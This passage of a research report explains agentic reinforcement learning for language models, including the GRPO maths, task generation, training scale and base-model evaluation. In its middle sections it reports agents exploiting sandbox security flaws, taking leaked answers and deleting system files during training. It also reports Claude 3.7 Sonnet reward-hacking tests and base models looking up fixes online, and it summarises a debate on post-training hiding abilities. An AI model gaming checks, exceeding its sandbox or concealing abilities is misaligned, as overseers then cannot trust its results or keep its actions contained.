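The agent-tuning projects of 2023 and 2024 trained on a few hundred to about 25,000 examples. Developers then kept training models to imitate good trajectories, but also had them practise on tasks that a program could check and learn from their own attempts. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about 85,000 such tasks. By September 2026, its training system needed millions of isolated computing environments at once. Most of the practice that developers have described was in software and web search, and companies with closed models have published far less.

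### How agentic reinforcement learning works

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a training task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. The environment is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer or container where the agent can run commands without affecting anything outside it. The verification system is a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded. For the SymPy bug, the problem is the user's complaint, the environment is a working copy of the library, and the verification system is the set of hidden tests.

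The best tasks are hard to solve but easy to check. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou that never repeats a city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. On the second day, the limits on meals and tickets depend on the price of the hotel. The agent has tools to list a city's hotels or look up train connections. It may have to search through many combinations to find a valid plan, but a short program can check a finished plan almost instantly.

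Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The model makes several attempts at one task, each in a fresh copy of the environment. The attempts differ because the model samples its words at random.
2. The checker gives each attempt a reward, often 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. An update makes the model more likely to repeat what it wrote in the better attempts and less likely to repeat what it wrote in the worse ones.

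Nobody has to supply a correct trajectory, so the model isn't limited to copying a teacher. It can also learn from failed attempts, which *AgentTuning* and *FireAct* mostly discarded.

### The group-relative advantage

DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, the company behind the GLM models, both build on an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model to estimate how well an attempt is likely to go. GRPO saves that expense by using the group's average as the yardstick. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, give the standard formula. If a group of G attempts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

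Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which gives 0.75 and −0.25 instead. The choice affects how much a rare result counts:

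| Successes out of 8 | Standard GRPO: success / failure | Mean only: success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – / 0 | – / 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 / −0.38 | 0.875 / −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 0.75 / −0.25 |
| 4 | 1.00 / −1.00 | 0.50 / −0.50 |
| 7 | 0.38 / −2.65 | 0.125 / −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 / – | 0 / – |

For each token that the model wrote, training then maximises

min(ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂)Aᵢ)

where ρ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that made the attempt. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits, so that one batch can't change the model too much. In the reasoning stage of *GLM-5* (2026), ε₁ was 0.2 and ε₂ was 0.28. Once a token from a successful attempt had become 28% more likely, the objective gave no further reward for raising it. Likewise, it stopped pushing down a token from a failed attempt after a fall of 20%.

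### Tool output and credit

A trajectory contains text from two sources, the model and the environment. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, write the probability of the interaction as a product over its turns:

P = ∏ₖ π(aₖ | Hₖ) × P_env(oₖ | Hₖ, aₖ)

Here aₖ is the model's action at turn k, oₖ is the environment's reply, and Hₖ is everything that came before. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Only the π terms depend on the model's weights, so the environment's terms contribute nothing to the gradient. Developers therefore mask tool output by setting its share of the loss to zero.

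Without the mask on tool output, rewarding a successful repair would also raise the probability of the words "all tests passed", and the model might learn to write test results instead of running the tests. Masking is more optional in imitation training, where it mattered in NVIDIA's midtraining but not in *FireAct*.

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the thirty-step SymPy run succeeds with an advantage of 1.73, the failed edit at step 13 is reinforced as strongly as the correct one at step 16. If another attempt finds the bug quickly and then breaks something else, the good search and the mistake both get −0.58. Over many attempts, these errors partly cancel, because useful actions appear more often in successes than in failures. But in longer runs more actions share a single reward, so it takes more attempts to tell the useful ones from the rest.

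Tao and colleagues assign credit more precisely for search tasks. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the starting model reads the transcript so far, and the method records how probable that copy finds the known correct answer. Let dₖ be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k calls, plus a small constant. The basic credit for the next call is

δₖ = log(dₖ / dₖ₊₁)

A web page that lowers d from 0.2 to 0.1 earns 0.69, while one that lowers it from 5.1 to 5.0 earns 0.02. The sum of these credits depends only on the first and last values of d, so an agent can't collect extra credit by adding pointless searches. The full method also takes the next few turns into account, since a search may just list a page that a later call opens. It keeps the final reward from GRPO.

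Trained with this method and no imitation stage, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 7.2 to 35.6 on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that uses a fixed collection of pages. A 30-billion-parameter version rose from 8.4 to 42.6. These gains reflect the training as a whole, not the credit method alone. The method requires a known answer, so it suits search better than software repair, where many different patches may be right.

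### Tasks that give no signal

If all eight attempts fail, each reward equals the group's average and each advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight succeed. The developer has then paid for eight long runs and the model has learned nothing from them. For a task with success rate p, the chance of this in a group of n attempts is pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ:

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 32 with no signal |
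|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 72% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% |
| 25% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.8% | Almost none |
| 95% | 66% | 19% |

With larger groups of attempts, fewer tasks give no training signal, but larger groups take more compute, so developers also choose tasks by difficulty. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, describe methods that keep picking tasks of intermediate difficulty as the model improves. DeepSeek kept only the general agent tasks that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. This filter is loose, because a task with a 1% success rate would pass it 63% of the time, even though most groups of eight attempts at that task would give no training signal.

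DeepSeek also tried to avoid easy tasks. It kept a generated search question only if several differently configured agents all got it wrong. On a random sample of 50 general tasks, the model that created them solved 12% and the best closed model solved 62%.

Because RL needs some successes to start from, developers usually begin with imitation. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a search agent that learned the general pattern of agent work from midtraining and SFT before RL. DeepSeek had reasoning examples without tools and tool-use examples without reasoning. It prompted the model to combine the two, which worked only occasionally, and then used RL to make the combination reliable.

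### How models came to build their own training tasks

In the chat era, agent data was scarce partly because environments took so much work to prepare. Developers have since handed much of that work to models. For DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek mined millions of GitHub bug reports and feature requests, along with the code changes that resolved them. An agent installed each project and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing test.

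Zhipu AI used a similar process for GLM-5 and built more than 10,000 software environments from thousands of projects in nine programming languages. For terminal work, agents wrote new tasks with tests, based on example tasks or technical web pages. In one pipeline, the agent revised its task until it passed automatic checks, and in another, a separate agent refined the tasks. The two pipelines together produced thousands of environments.

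By September 2026, DeepSeek was also training its model to write better tasks, rewarding it for tasks that were difficult and correct. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes coding tasks drawn from popular GitHub projects and from the work sessions of employees and partners, especially sessions where the model had done badly. One agent designs the task and another builds the environment. Several more then attempt the task, and an inspector looks for errors and ways to cheat. For office work, DeepSeek built imitation business software and used it to recreate situations where the model had failed.

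A developer that regularly collects its model's failures and trains on them could directly reduce headroom, because an outside evaluator would find fewer weaknesses that a better prompt or scaffold could fix. The effect should be largest for the kinds of work that the developer's own staff and partners do.

Generated tasks also brought new problems. During RL, DeepSeek's agents exploited security flaws and obtained leaked answers from servers that supplied software packages. Some deleted essential system files. DeepSeek tightened the sandboxes and counted crashes that agents caused as failed attempts. Zhipu AI excluded attempts that failed because the environment broke on its own.

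With long runs, waiting for the slowest attempt in each batch would have left expensive processors idle, so both companies update the model before every attempt has finished. Zhipu AI runs attempts and training on separate processors, while DeepSeek pauses unfinished attempts during each update and then resumes them with the new version. Either way, different parts of one attempt can come from different versions of the model. Zhipu AI discards an attempt if the oldest of those versions is too far out of date. DeepSeek found that short attempts finished first and dominated the early batches, so its system can discard some of the short ones.

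### The scale that open developers report

Moonshot AI's report on Kimi K2, from July 2025, described a system that could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. The company also assembled over 3,000 real tools and generated about 20,000 more to produce examples of tool use. Its successor, Kimi K2.5, learned through RL to divide work among several copies of itself. Later reports give larger figures, though not always for the same thing:

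| Date | Work | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *AgentTuning* | 1,866 trajectories, averaging 5.2 turns |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | More than 10,000 sandboxes at once |
| December 2025 | *DeepSeek-V3.2* | 85,267 RL tasks, including 4,417 in 1,827 generated environments |
| February 2026 | *GLM-5* | More than 10,000 software environments and thousands of terminal ones; over 1,000 attempts at once |
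| September 2026 | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Millions of sandboxes at once |
| October 2026 | Singhal and colleagues | Over a million trajectories, with about 30 million tool calls and 39 billion tokens |

The sandbox figures are a poor measure of growth in training. DeepSeek uses at least two containers for each attempt, one for the agent and one to manage the run, and it also runs evaluations on the same platform. A company may also run many experiments that never contribute to the final model.

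Trajectory counts are easier to compare. NVIDIA's collection of a million trajectories is more than 500 times as large as *AgentTuning*'s, though *AgentTuning* was a much smaller project. NVIDIA's trajectories average about 30 tool calls and 39,000 tokens, which makes them about 60 times as long as Llama 3's examples of reasoning and tool use. NVIDIA used the million trajectories for midtraining, and the count excludes the best ones, which it reserved for SFT.

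Midtraining became very large. GLM-5 was midtrained on 1 trillion tokens in sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, then 500 billion at up to 128,000 and 50 billion at up to 200,000. Only part of this was agent data, but Zhipu AI increased the share of artificial agent trajectories in the later stages. The mix also included about 10 million software issues paired with the code changes that resolved them, totaling 160 billion tokens. According to Singhal and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Next was midtrained on trillions of tokens and Kimi-Dev on about 150 billion. They also cite a finding from Cursor, which makes a code editor, that extra code pretraining for its Composer 2 model improved the results of later RL.

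Longer context windows also made room for agent tasks with more steps. At 400 tokens per step, Llama 2's fine-tuning sequences could hold about ten steps. GLM-5's SFT sequences, at 202,752 tokens, can hold about 500, and the million-token window of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could hold 2,500.

DeepSeek says that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 used more than 10% as much compute as pretraining it. A year earlier, the company reported about 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training for DeepSeek-V3 and 2.66 million of pretraining, a ratio of roughly 0.2%. On these figures, the ratio grew more than fiftyfold, but the two figures may not include the same work. The later one covers maths, general reasoning and chat as well as agents.

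Even with those doubts, training that costs a tenth as much as pretraining is much more than the modest effort described in the headroom hypothesis, so the resulting improvement can't by itself support the hypothesis. A small part of the training may have produced most of the improvement, but we can't tell from a total budget, because it doesn't show how quickly scores rose.

### What the closed developers disclosed

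OpenAI introduced its first widely available agents trained with RL in early 2025. Operator, released in January, used a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. Deep research, released in February, wrote reports from web sources. OpenAI said it had used the RL methods behind its o1 reasoning model to train deep research on real-world tasks that required a browser and Python. In April, the company said that RL had taught o3 and o4-mini when to use tools, and that it had increased RL training compute by another order of magnitude while developing o3. In May, it said it had trained codex-1 with RL on real coding tasks, where the model could keep running tests until they passed.

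The February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that the model sometimes wrote code to pass particular tests without solving the general problem. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during RL, which implies that the training included tasks graded by tests. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 said the company had devoted more compute to RL and used more complex environments, including some with multi-step actions and tools.

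These disclosures show when the three companies started using agentic RL but little about its scale. They don't give the number of environments, tasks or attempts, or separate agent training from other RL. OpenAI hasn't published the starting point for its tenfold increase, which also includes reasoning without tools.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* argues that open models had fallen behind on hard tasks partly because their developers spent too little compute on post-training. If so, developers of closed models were probably spending more on it. But this is a competitor's inference, and differences in pretraining could also explain part of the gap.

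### The formats that received the most training

DeepSeek-V3.2 has the most detailed public breakdown:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Share | Source of the problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59% | Generated by models |
| Software repair | 24,667 | 29% | Taken from real projects |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | 7% | Taken from existing sources |
| General tool use | 4,417 | 5% | Generated by models |

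These are shares of tasks, not of compute. A repair that takes hundreds of steps may use far more compute than a search question, and DeepSeek may have repeated some kinds of task more often than others.

Search suits RL because a question can take many steps to answer even when the answer is short and easy to check. Zhipu AI generated questions for GLM-5 from a collection of more than two million web pages. It removed questions that a model without tools could answer at least once in eight attempts and those that an early agent could solve in a few steps. *QUEST* (2026) went beyond short answers by training agents to write reports with citations, using artificial tasks with structured grading criteria.

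*GLM-5* describes a large set of environments for terminal work, while *DeepSeek-V3.2* has no separate category for it. Tool-using dialogue appears to have received less RL at first. By September 2026, DeepSeek was using its imitation business software to generate single-turn and multi-turn tasks of this kind.

Developers have also trained models with a wider range of scaffolds. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash with several versions of Claude Code, two other public scaffolds and its own. NVIDIA used trajectories from more than ten scaffolds because earlier work on Qwen3-Coder-Next had found that trajectories from one scaffold transferred poorly to others. That finding suggests that even a model with plenty of agent practice can suffer from format mismatch when the scaffold changes.

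Work that a program can't easily check has received much less of this training. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares deep research, software development, computer use and drug discovery, and finds that the main training approach in each depends on how much verifiable feedback is available. GLM-5 did get RL on writing, translation and role-play, but separately from its agent training. Making slides was a partial exception. The agent wrote them as web pages, and a program rendered the pages and checked their layout.

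The agentic task lists in both *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *GLM-5* leave out some common kinds of work, including laboratory experiments, projects in which the agent must wait days for other people to reply, and operating ordinary programs by mouse. OpenAI had trained Operator for something close to the last of these, though.

Recent open models are also weaker in science than in everyday software work. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash matches closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but trails much larger models on version 4.0, which requires expert scientific knowledge. *K2-Horizon* (2026) similarly reports that one of its models ranks first or second among open models on most agentic and coding benchmarks but is much further behind on hard science questions. Lack of practice may contribute to these gaps, but missing knowledge could also explain them, and DeepSeek's description supports that explanation.

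### Pretraining improved at the same time

Agentic scores rose quickly as agent training grew, but the underlying models were improving too. DeepSeek-V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion. GLM-5 had twice as many parameters as GLM-4.5 and more pretraining data. Before post-training, V4.1-Flash roughly matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model in knowledge, reasoning and coding, with a third of the parameters. The same agent data would probably have produced a better agent in 2026 than in 2024.

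DeepSeek attributes essentially all of the gains from V4.1-Flash's post-training to better data and environments rather than to training algorithms. This doesn't show how much of the model's overall improvement came from pretraining. The company's RL curves are better evidence of what agent training contributed, because they track models built on the same pretraining. Scores on several coding benchmarks kept rising as RL continued, both with a single scaffold and with a mixture of scaffolds.

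Those curves show the default score rising, but the attainable score may have risen too. When DeepSeek extended the maximum context during RL to a million tokens, results kept improving on very long tasks such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0. An evaluator who gave the model a much smaller token budget would miss some of that improvement, so the same training may have created new headroom while reducing what was there before.

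## How well do base models do agent tasks in a format that suits them?

Testing a base model shows how much agentic ability it has before post-training. The GPT-4 base model solved only 5% of METR's tasks, but METR had spent just a day or two on the prompt. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) put far more work into the format in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. The best of the six newer base models they tested fixed more than a third of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on a single attempt. However, some of these models may have been trained on agent tasks before post-training.

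### An agent task as a text to continue

The researchers, from Tencent Youtu Lab and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, turned each task into a document for the base model to continue. Their method, ASAP, uses no system prompt or chat template. The document is a log of steps, each with a Markdown heading, the model's thoughts, a command between two XML tags, and the command's output between two more. The scaffold stops the model at the command's closing tag, runs the command, adds the real output to the log and has the model continue, for up to 30 steps.

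The log already contains three steps when the base model takes over. These steps come from a run by an instruction-tuned model such as Kimi K2.5, and every base model gets the same three for a given task. They may show how the repository is laid out or open a file that looks relevant. The researchers checked that the steps didn't reveal the fix, and stopped at three because longer openings sometimes included parts of it.

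ASAP also allows the model one hint for each of two common types of failure. If the model submits before changing any source file, the scaffold rejects the submission and tells the model to edit at least one. If the model keeps repeating an action, the scaffold suggests a different approach. A second failure of the same type ends the run.

Each model made eight attempts at all 500 bugs in each of two scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, which the team had adapted to this format:

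| Base model | SWE-agent pass@1 | SWE-agent pass@8 | Bugs fixed in all 8 attempts | OpenHands pass@1 | OpenHands pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4 | 24.2 | 0 | 4.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 7.1 | 23.0 | 0 | 4.7 | 18.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 16.0 | 41.4 | 4 | 19.7 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.9 | 46.6 | 16 | 33.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.2 | 56.2 | 67 | 39.2 | 61.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.7 | 59.4 | 82 | 37.5 | 60.8 |

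The models were much less reliable than one might infer from their pass@8 scores. With SWE-agent, Qwen3-30B fixed about 120 bugs at least once but none of them every time. The scaffold still mattered, since switching to OpenHands raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 11 points and lowered Qwen3-30B's by 3. Scores ranged from 12.5 to 26.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and from 14.6 to 29.4 on BrowseComp-Plus.

The models seem to have cheated by searching online for the original fix in only 17 of 24,000 attempts. Some models may have remembered fixes from pretraining, though, because the fixes are public.

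### How much the format matters

The researchers compared four formats on a random sample of 100 bugs, with three attempts at each. These are the pass@1 scores:

| Format | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| JSON | 4.3 | 14.7 |
| Markdown | 21.7 | 30.7 |
| XML | 27.0 | 38.0 |
| Markdown and XML | 33.0 | 42.0 |

Qwen3.5 scored nearly eight times as high in the best format as in the worst, with the same weights and on the same bugs. The sample is small, so the difference between the last two rows could be partly luck, but the difference between the first and last rows is far too large to be luck. An evaluator who had tried only JSON would have concluded that the model could barely fix bugs.

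Unfamiliarity may not be the only reason JSON did so badly. In JSON, a common format for structured data, a program has to go inside a quoted string, so the model must write every line break and quotation mark in it as an escape sequence, such as `\n` for a line break. One slip can make the whole action unreadable. Zhipu AI describes this in *GLM-4.5* as an extra learning burden for agents, and switched its tool calls to XML-like tags to avoid most of it. None of the four formats was a chat template, so the comparison doesn't measure how much playing the part of an assistant hurts a base model's performance.

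The three opening steps also helped. Without them, Qwen3.5 scored 24.0 on the same sample, 9 points lower, and MiMo scored 28.0, 14 points lower. The steps show the model the format but also do some of the early searching, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Using openings written by a different model changed the scores by at most 3 points.

*Before They Can Solve*, an NVIDIA study by Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), shows in more detail how base models fail when the format is wrong. The researchers gave base models a transcript with plain-text labels, ending with a label that announced a tool call. One model continued with ordinary prose 48% of the time, and in more than half of those cases it went on to invent a tool result or a user message. It was writing a plausible transcript, as it was trained to do, but the researchers needed it to take one action and wait.

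The base model did better when the researchers wrote the first few characters of the tool call for it, so that prose would no longer fit. In a small test, the share of replies that contained a readable action rose from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the code from 10% to 27%. Asking the model to write a short plan first made the results worse, because the plan gave it more transcript to continue.

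### One model at five stages of training

The strongest evidence on format and skill comes from a 30-billion-parameter model that Qin's team trained itself. The team saved checkpoints during five stages of training and tested them all with ASAP in the SWE-agent scaffold. It calls every checkpoint a base model, although other developers would call the later stages midtraining.

Stage 1 was general pretraining. Stage 2 added questions, answers and examples of following instructions. Agent trajectories first appeared in stage 3.

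| Checkpoint | Training context | Trajectories in training | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of stage 2 | 8,000 tokens | No | 10.2 |
| Two thirds through stage 3 | 32,000 | Yes | 23.0 |
| End of stage 3 | 32,000 | Yes | 27.3 |
| End of stage 4 | 128,000 | Yes | 30.0 |
| End of stage 5 | 256,000 | Yes | 30.7 |

Stage 2 fixed most syntax errors, raising the share of valid tool calls from 80% to 97%, and 99% of the model's turns were readable. But the model fixed only 10% of the bugs, and only 36% of its attempts produced a patch that could be applied to the code. Malformed commands therefore can't explain most of its failures. For agentic work, this checkpoint is the study's closest equivalent to a chat-era model, because it had been trained on many questions and instructions but no trajectories.

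In stage 3, valid tool calls stayed about as common as before, but the model behaved differently. It edited source files on its own in 43% of attempts, ran tests in 66%, and got stuck in loops much less often. The share of attempts with a usable patch rose to 64%. About 43% of the usable patches fixed the bug, up from 28% in stage 2.

This counts against a narrow version of the mismatch explanation, in which the model can do the work but gets the syntax wrong. A broader version, in which the model also lacks the right working habits, is still possible. A model could learn from trajectories when to run the tests, or when to stop reading and start editing, without learning anything new about programming. The improvement in the patches looks more like a gain in skill, though a model that tests its work will also submit better patches.

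Stage 3 also quadrupled the context length. A thirty-step run, estimated earlier at 12,000 tokens, is longer than any stretch of text the stage 2 model had trained on. The researchers extended that model's window with YaRN, a standard technique, but a model may work poorly in an extended window. So some of the jump from 10% to 27% may come from the model being able to use the earlier part of the log. Separating this effect from the effect of training on trajectories would require training one model on longer documents without trajectories and another on short trajectories at the old length.

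Stages 4 and 5 lengthened the context eightfold and added only 3 points, but most runs may already have fitted into 32,000 tokens. Singhal and colleagues tested the effect of trajectories more directly by midtraining a Nemotron model at a context of 256,000 tokens, once with trajectories and once without. After identical fine-tuning, the model midtrained with trajectories scored 63.5 on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 60.5 for the one midtrained without them and 59.7 for a model with no midtraining. This suggests that the gain came mostly from the trajectories rather than the longer context. However, the fine-tuning used 100 billion tokens, many of them from agent work, so it could have made up for what the other two models lacked.

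Gains on ordinary benchmarks did not match gains on ASAP. During the last third of stage 3, the model's average on a large set of knowledge, maths, reasoning and coding tests rose by 0.09 points, while its ASAP score rose by 4.4. In the last third of stage 2, the ordinary average rose by 2.3 points and the ASAP score by 0.7. Training on questions mainly improved answers to questions and did little for agentic work, even in a format that suited the model.

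### What changed after post-training

Qin and colleagues also compared two of the public base models with their post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. The figures are percentages of all attempts, except in the fourth row, where they are percentages of the attempts in which a test failed.

| Behaviour | Qwen3.5-35B base | Qwen3.5-35B post-trained | MiMo-V2.5 base | MiMo-V2.5 post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
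| Fixed the bug | 34.2 | 49.4 | 37.7 | 74.0 |
| Made a valid edit to the source code | 70.0 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 96.3 |
| Ran tests | 85.9 | 96.8 | 76.8 | 99.8 |
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.8 | 63.8 | 28.3 | 57.3 |
| Explicitly submitted its work | 20.6 | 52.2 | 26.8 | 89.0 |
| Ended with an empty patch | 22.6 | 13.0 | 34.7 | 1.6 |

The biggest changes after post-training were in completing tasks and responding to failure. Both base models ran tests in most attempts, but they revised their code after fewer than a third of failed tests. The post-trained models revised theirs about twice as often.

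By a rough estimate, about half of MiMo's gain came from submitting fewer empty patches. The base model fixed the bug in 58% of the attempts where it submitted a non-empty patch. If that rate had stayed the same while empty patches fell to 1.6% of attempts, the score would have risen from 38% to about 57%. This estimate is probably too high, because the bugs the base model gave up on were probably harder than average. The same calculation for Qwen3.5 accounts for only about 4 points of its 15-point gain.

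The failures the researchers examined fit this difference. The MiMo base model often kept exploring without editing anything, but when it did edit, its changes were usually small and correct. Qwen3.5 edited more readily, but more often changed the wrong part of the code or broke something else. MiMo's weakness seems to be a lack of practice at finishing, whereas Qwen3.5 more often lacked a correct solution.

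The researchers warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two groups of models followed different protocols. The base models had three opening steps, hints and a special format, while the post-trained models used the original SWE-agent scaffold. Without the opening steps, the base models would have scored lower, widening the gap. The post-trained models can also score higher than they did here. Yu and colleagues list 69.2 for the post-trained Qwen3.5-35B on the same benchmark, about 20 points above its score in this comparison.

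The team also fine-tuned four of the base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran them in SWE-agent. The two weakest improved the most, Qwen3-30B from 7.4 to 19.6 and Gemma 4 from 7.1 to 18.7. The two Qwen3.5 models gained only about 3 points each, so a suitable format and three opening steps had already brought out nearly as much performance as this fine-tuning did. But the team used a light recipe and didn't design it to maximize scores.

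### Have these base models already practised?

A high base-model score is evidence of ability gained from ordinary text only if the model hasn't already trained on agent work, which is doubtful for recent models. Zhipu AI added large numbers of synthetic agent trajectories to the midtraining of GLM-4.5, in the same stage that extended its context to 128,000 tokens, but its report leaves unclear whether the released base model comes from before or after that stage. The midtraining recipe in *daVinci-Dev* (2026) includes 3.1 billion tokens of agent runs in real software environments, including failed runs, and *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes generating new trajectories because the existing ones covered too few kinds of task.

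Qwen3.5-9B's ASAP score was three times that of Qwen3-30B, an earlier model with over three times as many parameters, which suggests a difference in training. Agent data in pretraining or midtraining could explain the gap, but so could better data of other kinds.

Yu and colleagues ran six base models on SWE-bench Verified, giving them only the task description and no opening steps. Five of them, including the base versions of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Nemotron models, fixed none of the issues. Qwen3.5-35B fixed 20.2%, even though three of the other five do better than it after post-training. The researchers suspect that Qwen3.5-35B had prior practice, and think familiarity with the format of agent work is a likelier reason for its score than coding ability.

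The other models may still be able to program despite scoring zero. In another test, the team gave base models a stronger agent's successful run, cut off just before the step that fixed the bug, and let them continue for up to three steps. With eight attempts at each of 98 such openings, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's base model fixed 68% of the bugs. The stronger agent had usually done most of the searching by then, so the model needed only to recognise what was left to do and write it. The test is therefore weak evidence of whether the model could have reached that point by itself.

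Qwen3.5-35B is the only model that both studies ran from start to finish. Its 20.2% score is close to the 24% it got with ASAP's format and no opening steps, so the studies don't conflict on that model. Neither study shows whether ASAP would have helped the DeepSeek and Nemotron models.

This limits what we can learn from ASAP about the chat era. The oldest models it tested date from 2025, when developers were already adding agent data before post-training. The stage 2 checkpoint, which scored 10%, is more relevant because its developers know it wasn't trained on trajectories.

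### Agent tasks as exam questions

A year before ASAP, part of the same team wrote in *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) that it was "not feasible" to evaluate base models on real agent tasks from start to finish. They instead cut successful runs into 5,982 questions that a base model can answer after seeing a few worked examples.

In some questions, the model sees the first part of a run and has to choose the next step, with steps from later in the run as wrong answers. In others, it has to pick out the faulty piece of code or the patch that works, or write the next command exactly as the original agent did. About 3,700 of the questions are about software, and the rest are about online research.

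Existing tests for base models were poor guides to agentic performance. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 differed by 30 points on SWE-bench Verified after post-training. APTBench tracked the SWE-bench scores much more closely, and Yu and colleagues confirmed this on ten other pairs of base and post-trained models. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.88 for APTBench's software questions and −0.39 for HumanEval, an older test of writing short programs.

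But the same team audited 1,682 of the software questions and judged 43% of them invalid, because the official answer was wrong or wasn't the only right one. One question had two identically worded options, only one of which counted as correct. If a test with so many faulty questions still ranks models well, part of what it measures may be familiarity with the way agents write. Another weakness of the correlation is that a developer who puts agent data into pretraining probably also puts more of it into post-training. Singhal and colleagues, also at NVIDIA, found that measures of this general kind didn't reliably predict results after post-training.

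Format is also a problem with static questions. The larger GLM-4.5 model scored 0 on writing the next command in a bug fix, while the smaller GLM-4.5-Air scored 27. It is much more likely that the larger model failed to handle the prompt than that it was completely unable to write the next command.

### Is it worth testing base models at all?

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to judging base models by whether their answers are right, because the most likely continuation of a text is sometimes a wrong answer. A good textbook may print a mistaken solution to explain the mistake, and a base model could do the same. So its wrong answers may not be real attempts at the task, and conclusions about its reasoning may not carry over to the post-trained version.

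This is a strong objection to reading low scores as inability, as the JSON result illustrates, but it is weaker against high scores. A model may complete a simple logical pattern by accident, but it is hard to see how it could repair a third of 500 software bugs that way unless it remembered the fixes.

Safety researchers are also interested in base models because post-training might teach a model to stop showing an ability without removing it. The opening post of *run evals on base models too*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the concern that Google DeepMind tested only post-trained models for dangerous capabilities. It compares such post-training to training a chess program to put up a good fight and then lose. The program would still need to be strong at chess, but its rating wouldn't reflect that.

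One reply argues that the reverse is true for agentic work, because developers train their models to be good at software. It cites METR's result for the GPT-4 base model and predicts that base models will keep doing worse than post-trained ones, even with a lot of prompting. Another reply argues that abilities from pretraining should show up best in the format in which the model learned them, such as standard game notation for chess.

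ASAP gives each reply some support. Format made a very large difference, and a base model can now fix bugs that METR's result might have suggested it couldn't. But both post-trained models did better than their base versions, even though the base versions had extra help. For an evaluator who fears that post-training has hidden an ability, the first reply suggests a better test, which is to train a version of the model to do its best at every task, with no safety restrictions. Base models are more useful to developers, who can use them to see which stage of training added an ability.

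## What do comparisons of open checkpoints show about agent training?

A recent post-trained model has usually had both chat training and agent training, so comparing it with its base version can't show what each kind of training contributed. To separate the two, researchers would need base, chat-tuned and agent-tuned versions of one pretrained model, all tested on the same knowledge questions and agentic tasks with the same scaffold and token budget. None of the public comparisons below includes all three versions, but some isolate part of the effect.

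### The difference in differences

Write A for a model's score on agentic tasks and K for its score on knowledge questions. The difference in differences is the change in A minus the change in K, going from the chat-tuned version to the agent-tuned one:

(A_agent − A_chat) − (K_agent − K_chat)

If the agentic score rises by 20 points and the knowledge score by 5, the result is 15. Subtracting the knowledge change helps because the agent-tuned version is often newer and was trained on more text, and a general improvement in the model should raise both scores.

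The method assumes that the two scores would have changed by the same amount without the agent training, which is doubtful when one benchmark is near its maximum.

Chat training would have hidden some of a model's ability if the base model did better than the chat version on agentic tasks when each had a format that suited it, such as the step-by-step log that Qin and colleagues used.

### Qwen's assistant and its coding sibling

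Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen3-Next Instruct, a general assistant, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, a model for coding agents, on the same 80-billion-parameter base. The knowledge scores below come from *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), which labels the older model only "Qwen3-Next", presumably meaning the Instruct version. The SWE-bench Verified score for Qwen3-Next Instruct comes from *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), by Kuaishou's Klear team. SuperGPQA is a larger set of graduate-level questions in the style of GPQA.

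| Benchmark | Qwen3-Next Instruct | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
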